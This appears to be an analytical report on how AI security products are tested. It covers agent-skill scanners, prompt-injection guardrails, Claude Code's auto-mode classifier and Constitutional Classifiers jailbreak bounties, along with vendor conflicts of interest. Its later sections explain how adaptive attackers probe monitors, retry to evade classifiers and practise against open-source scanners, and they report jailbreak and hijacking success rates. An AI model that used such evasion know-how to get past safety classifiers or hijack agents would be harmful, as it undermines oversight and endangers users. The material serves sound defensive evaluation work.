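The Standard's definition of fairness requires that laboratories disclose any material conflicts of interest and that vendors be able to comment on a test without fear of retaliation. According to AMTSO, the Standard's purposes also include disclosure of where the samples came from and who had access to them before the test. That information would have helped anyone reading a comparison based on Cylance's 48 files.

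The Standard calls the kind of product that Qihoo submitted a "golden sample". This is a version that the vendor builds to do as well as possible, or to do well in a particular kind of test, but doesn't distribute to its wider user base.

AMTSO's confirmation of compliance covers only this process. AMTSO says the Standard does not assure the accuracy of the results, so a laboratory could follow every rule and still use a poor collection of samples.

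The Standard also permits paid tests. A third party that commissions a test can act as the "tester" itself if the laboratory agrees, and the laboratory then counts as its subcontractor. AMTSO doesn't confirm private tests, meaning tests that are not intended for publication. This should limit selective publication to some extent, because a vendor that waits to see its score before announcing the test has missed the deadline for notice. The vendor can still publish the score without AMTSO's confirmation.

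Vendors had a large part in writing these rules, so the rules aren't independent of them. Ten of the 15 people in the working group for version 1.2 worked for security vendors, and two worked for testing laboratories. An NSS Labs employee and two people from Cylance had contributed to an earlier version, and the makeup of the working group doesn't prove NSS Labs' allegations.

AMTSO's definition of malware includes electronic data that can damage a user's data or mislead users. A malicious skill seems to qualify, so a laboratory could probably test skill scanners under the Standard. AMTSO's draft guidelines for agent security products would cover how to design the test.

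### SkillFortify on its developer's samples

Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, developed the skill scanner SkillFortify and tested it on his own benchmark. The first version of his paper, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), reported an F1 of 96.95% and no false alarms on 270 malicious and 270 harmless items. The tool's download page on PyPI advertised the same score.

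A program generated all 540 items in the benchmark, and real incidents supplied only the types of attack, but that page describes the benchmark as containing samples "from documented real-world incidents". The page also gives a detection rate of 94.12%, which is impossible with 270 malicious items, since 254 detections would be 94.07% and 255 would be 94.44%.

Bhardwaj later repeated the measurements with a newer release of SkillFortify and revised the paper. The scanner now caught 250 of the 270 malicious items, which lowered its F1 to 96.15%, and it still raised no false alarms. Bhardwaj had first reported that tracking the flow of information through a skill revealed attacks that pattern matching missed, but it revealed no such attacks in the new measurements.

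In the held-out-source test by Wang and colleagues, SkillFortify caught 25.3% of the malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. One of the three held-out sources was Bhardwaj's own benchmark. Without that benchmark, SkillFortify's macro-F1 fell from 0.349 to 0.254.

The published totals make it possible to work out how SkillFortify did on each part of the test:

| Samples | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
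|---|---|---|
| From Bhardwaj's benchmark | 87 of 90 (97%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| From the other two sources | 125 of 749 (17%) | 272 of 455 (60%) |

SkillFortify was almost perfect on its developer's samples, but on samples from other sources it flagged harmless skills at more than three times the rate it flagged malicious ones.

Nothing in these results suggests cheating, and Wang and colleagues say specifically that the difference is not evidence of memorization. A developer with certain attacks in mind may naturally write both rules that detect them and samples that contain them. The developer may also write harmless samples that do nothing suspicious, whereas real skills often run programs and connect to the internet. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in the revised paper and calls harmless skills from real installations "the sterner test".

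The comparison isn't entirely fair to SkillFortify because, like the other scanners in that test, it scanned only each skill's SKILL.md file. Nearly all the malicious skills in the second row came from SkillHarm and all the harmless ones from ATR, so the rates might be quite different for skills from other sources. But Wang and colleagues and Bhardwaj both counted a skill as flagged if it had a finding of medium severity or higher, so a difference in threshold can't explain the gap.

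SkillFortify's promotional material also emphasises mathematical guarantees, which could give users too much confidence in a clean result. Bhardwaj's theorem is about whether a skill can exceed its declared permissions, within the kinds of behaviour that the scanner models. As Bhardwaj explains in the revised paper, the theorem does not prove that SkillFortify will detect every malicious skill. The scanner missed 20 on Bhardwaj's own benchmark.

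Bhardwaj did not run any rival scanners on his samples. He explained that the rivals hadn't published reproducible, labeled benchmarks and that running closed commercial products would raise licensing problems. Neither reason seems to rule out testing Cisco's scanner, which is open source and didn't need its own benchmark to scan his samples.

### Tencent's benchmark and Tencent's scanner

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) announced SkillTrustBench, a benchmark that Tencent's security researchers created with a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The benchmark contains 5,520 test cases built from a pool of 62,652 skills. Tencent also makes the A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) scanner, so it has an interest in how scanners rank.

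At the launch in June 2026, Tencent's ranking of scanners did not include A.I.G. It covered Cisco's scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and skill-vetter running in two different agents, all with the DeepSeek v4 Flash model. Skill-vetter in OpenClaw came first. Cisco's scanner had a good detection rate but flagged 24% of harmless skills, and SkillSpector missed the most.

Tencent's second ranking compared LLMs, using A.I.G as the scanner for every model. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* lists A.I.G with DeepSeek v4 Flash at an F1 of 0.985. On the leaderboard's 556 cases, this works out to 389 of 390 risky skills caught and 11 false alarms on 166 normal ones.

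Leaving A.I.G out of the scanner ranking spared Tencent the awkwardness of declaring itself the winner. But the second ranking still promotes A.I.G, and readers can easily compare its score with its rivals' scores. That comparison would not be entirely fair, because Tencent ran a beta version of its own scanner and knew the benchmark better than anyone else.

Yang and colleagues' test is a partial check on Tencent's results. Using a DeepSeek model, they also found that, of the three rival scanners, skill-vetter had the best balance, Cisco's had the most false alarms, and SkillSpector had the lowest detection rate. This is some reason to trust Tencent's ranking of its rivals. But A.I.G did much less well in their test than on Tencent's benchmark. It caught 80% of the malicious skills, and only 9% of the 95 real ones, compared with 99.7% of risky skills on the leaderboard. Its false alarm rate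 was about 7% in both. The samples, version and threshold all differed, so the gap could have several causes, but a buyer shouldn't expect 99.7% elsewhere.

Tencent also chose a scoring rule that affects the ranking. The leaderboard counts both malicious and suspicious skills as risky, and 105 of its 390 risky cases are only suspicious. A scanner that flagged every malicious skill and correctly did not flag the suspicious ones would get a detection rate of 73%. SkillTrustBench covers insecure coding as well as deliberate attacks, so this rule makes sense for a general skill reviewer, but it is less suitable for comparing how well scanners detect malice.

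Independent tests can also include samples made by vendors. SkillTrustBench, which Tencent and its partners made, supplied about a third of the malicious records that Wang and colleagues collected and almost three-quarters of the harmless ones they considered reliable enough to use. Wang and colleagues combined and checked the samples independently, but Tencent and its partners had designed many of them.

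### NVIDIA's part in the ClawHub study

Koc and colleagues, who compared ClawHub's three scanners, work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA. Both organisations had reasons to prefer the conclusion that the scanners complement one another. That conclusion justifies ClawHub's decision to run all three, and it offers an explanation other than error for the many flags that only SkillSpector raised.

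Still, they published unfavorable results, such as SkillSpector's last place on the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, and released the data, so the counts seem reliable. The interpretation deserves more caution, particularly since Xiong and Zhang's reviewers disagreed with many of the scanners' flags.

### Snyk's test of rival scanners

In February 2026, the security vendor Snyk tested several rival community-made scanners and concluded in *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) that they gave users a false sense of security.

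Its main experiment used one skill, which Snyk had built to look like a tool for deploying websites but send the name of the user's computer to an outside server. A scanner called Skill Defender labeled the skill clean, then labeled itself dangerous, with 20 findings. Snyk also reported that another scanner, SkillGuard, was itself malicious. ClawHub had removed SkillGuard by the time the article appeared.

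These findings are useful as individual cases. A scanner that is really malware is a serious problem even if others work, and Skill Defender did miss an attack. But one missed attack and one scanner flagging itself are too few cases to establish a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Snyk also chose the attack, and its article doesn't report whether two of the other scanners it discusses, Agent Tinman and Ferret Scan, detected it.

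The article ends by recommending Snyk's own scanner, mcp-scan. Snyk says its approach can catch the test skill, but doesn't show the scan or report how many harmless skills mcp-scan flags. Snyk also has a commercial interest in which scanners people choose, as it has partnered with the software company Vercel to check skills when people install them from Skills.sh.

On *MalSkillBench*, Snyk's Agent Scan caught 77% of the real malicious skills but only 29% of the full set. It would therefore also have failed many tests in which a rival picked a single malicious skill for it to scan.

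### SecureIQLab's test plan

Laboratories have begun to test products that protect AI systems. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (March 2026) is a plan for testing products that inspect prompts, retrieved documents and model outputs while an AI application is running. It therefore covers prompt scanners but not tools that only check skills before installation. The laboratory considered 18 products for the test, including Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and Check Point's Lakera. The results were scheduled to be published on 20 July 2026.

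SecureIQLab says the test was independently funded and that no vendor commissioned it, but vendors can pay to use their results in marketing. This arrangement gives the laboratory less reason to favour any one vendor than a commission would, but it still earns more if several vendors like their scores enough to advertise them. SecureIQLab promises that participation won't influence scores, and AMTSO's Standard also requires it to disclose conflicts of interest and funding.

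A vendor can ask to withdraw on three grounds: its product is outside the scope of the test, the product isn't generally available yet, or publication would not serve the public interest. The last ground is vague, and vendors can ask until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their preliminary scores. Two rules limit the potential for abuse. SecureIQLab decides whether to grant each request, and it lists a vendor that withdraws after testing as "Tested, not published", so readers at least know that a result exists.

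SecureIQLab gives vendors two weeks to dispute their results. If a vendor shows that the laboratory misconfigured its product, SecureIQLab can run a limited retest. It applies any change in scoring to all vendors. This process should catch mistakes like the one that NSS Labs acknowledged in its test of Falcon. SecureIQLab makes the final decision and won't change results after publishing them.

The plan has 32 scenarios, of which eight test for false alarms. They include:

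- security training material that discusses prompt injection
- a malicious message that the user has quoted for analysis
- an order number that resembles a password
- a long contract that the user wants summarised

A crude scanner is likely to fail on these kinds of text, so the test should be harder to pass than one that uses only ordinary requests. However, the plan's scoring table covers only attacks, so it is unclear how much a false alarm would lower a product's score.

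For each attack, a product scores 100% for blocking and logging it, 75% for blocking without logging, 25% for logging without blocking, and 0% for doing neither. A product that logged every attack and blocked none would score 25% while preventing no harm. Buyers who care mainly about prevention would need to see how often each product earned each score.

### NSS Labs' method and its backers

NSS Labs closed in 2020, but a laboratory with that name is operating again. In April 2026, it released a method for testing AI protection products (NSS Labs, 2026). The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft and the misuse of agents' tools. Keysight Technologies, the lead partner, helps build the test environments.

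NSS Labs doesn't give full details of the attacks in advance, so vendors can't tune their products to every case. It plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Near-copies of the same attack add little evidence, so the large number of variations may not make the test very precise.

The laboratory tests each product on the features its vendor publicly documents, and does not intend to declare a single winner. It would be unfair to fail a prompt scanner for not controlling an agent's tools if its vendor never said it could. But vendors can also avoid tests by documenting fewer features, so buyers will need to check which tests each product wasn't given as well as how it scored.

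Vendors had some involvement in the work leading up to this. A month earlier, NSS Labs published a white paper on testing AI guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, according to IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). All three sell products of this kind, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields and the F5 product on SecureIQLab's list. The white paper is separate from the test method, and the article doesn't specify whether their support included money. Vendors know how such products work and fail, so their advice may well have improved the paper, but a buyer would still want to know whether they influenced which attacks the laboratory treats as important.

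### The case for tests by vendors

Vendors often have access that outsiders lack. Koc and colleagues could match 67,453 skills to the registry's own verdicts because some of the team worked with the registry. Tencent was already scanning about 50,000 ClawHub skills before it released its benchmark. An outside laboratory would have to collect the skills itself and might never see those a registry had removed.

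Vendors can also publish quickly. Snyk warned about a malicious scanner in February 2026, about four months after the skill format appeared, whereas SecureIQLab scheduled more than three months between the start of testing and publication. An early report from an interested party is more useful than a careful one published in July when hundreds of people have installed a fake scanner.

Vendors' best defence is to let other people check their work. Bhardwaj published SkillFortify's code, the program that generates his benchmark, and a record of the verdict on every item. Tencent published its dataset and the exact cases behind its leaderboard. Because both benchmarks were public, Wang and colleagues could include them in their own and see how SkillFortify performed on other people's samples.

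An open test by a vendor can be easier to trust than a closed one by a laboratory, because outsiders can check it. SecureIQLab asks readers to contact it for details of its scenarios, and NSS Labs withholds some test cases from vendors. Both have good reason, since vendors could tune their products to published attacks, but outsiders then have to rely on the laboratory's judgement.

Releasing a scanner and its test samples only helps if someone uses them to check the vendor's result, though. Anyone could have run SkillFortify on other skills from the day Bhardwaj released it, but a user who read only the download page would have seen a score of 96.95% and no false alarms. Published samples may also still be unrepresentative. A vendor's result is most convincing when another team has reproduced it on samples the vendor didn't choose. Another team tested SkillFortify this way and could not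 reproduce its score.

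## Attackers who adapt to the scanner

An adaptive attacker looks at what the scanner blocks, changes the attack and tries again. Real attackers can do this, but even an independent test on fresh samples usually leaves it out. In most of the tests described so far, the tester chose the attacks first and then ran the scanner on them.

### Average and worst case

A detection rate is an average over the attacks in a test. Suppose attack number *i* gets past the scanner with probability *p*ᵢ. A test with *n* attacks then estimates:

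average success rate = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

An adaptive attacker has no reason to use all *n* attacks equally often. They want the one that works best:

adaptive success rate = the highest *p* among all the attacks they can find

An attacker who can find the tested attacks could do at least as well as the average across them, because the highest value in a set can't be below the average. The average doesn't set a maximum, because the attacker may also find attacks that nobody put in the test.

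Suppose a scanner always blocks 98 of 100 malicious skills and always misses the other two, giving it a detection rate of 98%. An attacker who has the same 100 skills and submits them in random order will need an average of about 34 tries to find one that gets through. They can then publish that skill under many names, and the scanner will detect none of the copies until the vendor reacts.

The number of tries matters even if no attack works reliably. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

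1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 1% chance per try, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding within 15 tries and a 63% chance within 100. Repeated tries can work against LLM-based scanners because their verdicts on the same skill vary from run to run.

Some testers report success rates by number of attempts. According to The Decoder, attackers in a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the Opus 5 success rate would be about 0.13% per attempt. A vendor could quote either the 15-attempt rate or the per-attempt rate for the same test.

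### What a test should state about the attacker

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. The report of a test should state:

- what the attacker knew about the scanner, which could be anything from its name to its full code
- how many tries the attacker had
- what feedback the attacker got after each try, such as a verdict, a score or a list of findings
- how much effort the attacker put in, including their time, skill and tools

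It also helps to know whether the vendor could update the scanner during the test.

It would often be unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows nothing about a skill scanner and has only one try at evading it. Cisco's Skill Scanner is open source, so anyone can read its rules and run it privately as often as they like. Scan results on ClawHub help honest publishers correct false alarms, but they also give dishonest publishers the same feedback.

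### No successes in 720 runs

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which no attacks succeeded. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks the agent's actions before they go ahead, instead of the user having to approve each one. Other classifiers look for malicious instructions in web pages, files and other material the agent reads.

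Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this protection with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

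The 3/*n* rule for zero false alarms also gives a 95% upper bound here, which depends on what counts as an independent case:

| What counts as an independent case | Cases | Highest success rate compatible with zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 720 | About 0.4% |
| Every scenario | 72 | About 4% |

The 0.4% bound assumes that the runs are independent, but the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack. If the model recognises that attack once, it will probably recognise it again. The 4% bound is therefore safer for predicting results in new scenarios of the same kind. For any single scenario, ten failed attempts are compatible with an attack success rate as high as 26%.

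Neither bound covers attacks chosen after seeing the defence. The attacks in this test were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the results. The test therefore measures how well attacks built for one model transfer to others, but an attacker targeting Opus 5 in auto mode can refine attacks against that same setup.

The test also provides little evidence about what auto mode added. With the safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had about two attacks to prevent. AMTSO's baseline rule would exclude nearly all the scenarios from the calculation.

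The attacks were not all duds, however. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding agent, Codex, they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in a mode called Auto-review, or about 137 and 42 times in 720 runs. The test therefore provides better evidence that Auto-review prevents harm than that auto mode does, even though auto mode had the better score. (OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.)

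### Attacks aimed at auto mode

Two other tests on the same page reveal more about Anthropic's classifier because they showed it harmful actions directly, so the model had no chance to refuse first.

Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The other test came closer to an adaptive attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, looking for ones the classifier missed. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old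 one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Apollo had shared. But Apollo had run the same attacks on the old version, so the 7% doesn't show how often it would have succeeded after another two weeks attacking the new one. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, where most harmful actions are not designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

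Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that his attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three or four runs out of five. Five runs is a tiny sample, but three successes are enough to rule out a success rate below about 15% for that attack. His result and the commissioned test's zero in 720 can both be correct, because that test sampled one set of attacks and Rehberger looked for others.

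### Anthropic's trials with people free to adapt

Some developers invite outsiders to attack a defence and pay those who succeed. Anthropic has done this several times with its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike a prompt scanner, the classifiers check the model's answers as well as the user's prompts.

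Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the trial they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

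None of the 113 reports met the target. Nine showed substantive answers to more than six questions, so the system leaked some harmful information. Another report seemed at first to have succeeded, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the surrounding software, which could release some text after the classifier had flagged it. In AMTSO's terms, the system had detected the attack without fully preventing it.

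The classifiers in this trial also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so hardly anyone could have used them in practice.

Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and tested it on a fixed set of artificial jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% for the same model without the classifiers. No single way of transforming the prompts worked on all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

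Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of a public demonstration that February, which seems to have used this improved kind of classifier. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended after five days, it would have recorded no successes.

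*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the successors in the same way. The table compares its final system with the two earlier trials.

| | First trial | February 2025 demonstration | Successor system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 | Not stated |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | About 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Target | Ten questions with one method | Eight questions with one method | Eight questions with one method |
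| Universal jailbreaks | None | One | None |
| False alarm cost | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 points more refusals, if it used the improved version | 0.05% of traffic refused |

The successor is much more practical than the system in the first trial. At its refusal rate, a company whose staff sent 100,000 harmless prompts a day would see at most about 50 refusals. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the earlier classifiers.

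It is less certain that the successor is harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Participants found one in about 198,000 attempts on the successor, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If the two systems were equally easy to break, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This assumes attempts are independent, which is generous because participants learn from their failures and share some habits.

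A public trial can also miss what more capable attackers would find. Participants found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The choice of target

Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal of its first trial. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

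Anthropic chose the stricter target on the assumption that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make such a weapon. If so, a method that gets answers to three questions out of ten does much less harm than one that gets answers to all ten. This argument doesn't apply to skill scanners, because a malicious skill that steals passwords has to get past the scanner only once. A trial that required one method to work on eight different skills would therefore make a skill scanner look safer than it is.

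### Government work on agent hijacking

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published experiments on agent hijacking, a type of prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. CAISI concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, because attackers can find new weaknesses in a system that resists known attacks. It also recommended trying each attack several times and looking at results for individual tasks as well as the average. An agent may resist most hijacking attempts but still be easy to trick into one particularly damaging task.

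More recently, CAISI worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies to analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI considers such competitions a better way to measure how well defences will work against real adversaries. In another public competition, participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. One patient person could make 30 attempts in an afternoon.

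*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the competition with 13 models, reports that each AI company received the attacks on its own models, the British and American institutes received the full dataset, and the public received only part of it. This lets developers fix weaknesses without making every working attack public. But once the competition is over, the recorded attacks are a fixed sample. A later model that resists all of them has only been tested against attacks developed on its predecessors.

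### Malware writers who checked before release

Malware writers were adapting to antivirus products long before anyone used LLMs as scanners. They could obtain the same products as their victims and test a new file against them before releasing it. Some paid a service to do the testing. According to the US Department of Justice, one such service, Scan4you, operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and promised customers that it would not share their files with antivirus companies. By contrast, VirusTotal shares files with security companies, so a malware writer who tests a file there risks exposing it.

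Laboratories mostly collected malware after its writers had released it. By then, vendors might have had days or weeks to add detection for files their products had missed on the first day. A high score could therefore accurately describe protection against malware already in circulation but provide little evidence of how well the product would stop an attacker who had just checked a new file against it. Such checks before release may also partly explain why frozen products missed so much new malware in AV-Comparatives' 2010 test.

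When a service only scanned files, these checks couldn't tell a malware writer whether the full product would stop the program once it was running. An attacker facing a skill scanner that only reads files has less to worry about, because there is no later stage that could produce a different result from the attacker's own test.

It is harder for attackers to practice unnoticed against a scanner that runs on the vendor's own servers. Anthropic points out that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. The vendor can't see attackers testing an open-source scanner on their own computers, so the openness that makes a vendor's results easier to check also makes it easier to practice attacks undetected.

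### Lazy attackers and shared methods

Adaptive tests may exaggerate the risk if most real attackers don't work this hard. Evidence from skills partly supports this view. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the real skills in *MalSkillBench* that tried to deliver malware, so few of those attackers tried hard to evade well-known antivirus engines, or at least few succeeded. But these skills may have been collected because they were easy to detect, which would make attackers look lazier than they are.

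Trial conditions can also be unusually favourable to attackers. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal use it could respond to attacks as it discovered them.

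But a publisher who gets one malicious skill past a scanner can upload dozens more like it, and even less capable attackers can copy them. One publisher was behind more than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. That publisher may not have adapted to any scanner, but the case shows how one person's method can come to dominate the attacks in a registry.

A made-up example shows how much copying matters. Suppose 95 of 100 attackers are lazy and get past a scanner 5% of the time, while the other five adapt and succeed 60% of the time. About eight of the 100 attacks will succeed, close to the 5% that a test on ordinary samples would suggest. If half of the lazy attackers then copy the adaptive attackers' method, about 34 will succeed.

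How long an attack method keeps working depends on how quickly the vendor notices it and how well the fix works. If the vendor blocks the method within a day, few people may have time to copy it, and the average over ordinary samples will be a reasonable guide to most users' risk. If the method works for months, the result from adaptive attacks will be the better guide. A fix may be only partial: in Apollo's retest, the strengthened classifier still missed about half of the attacks that had got past the old one.
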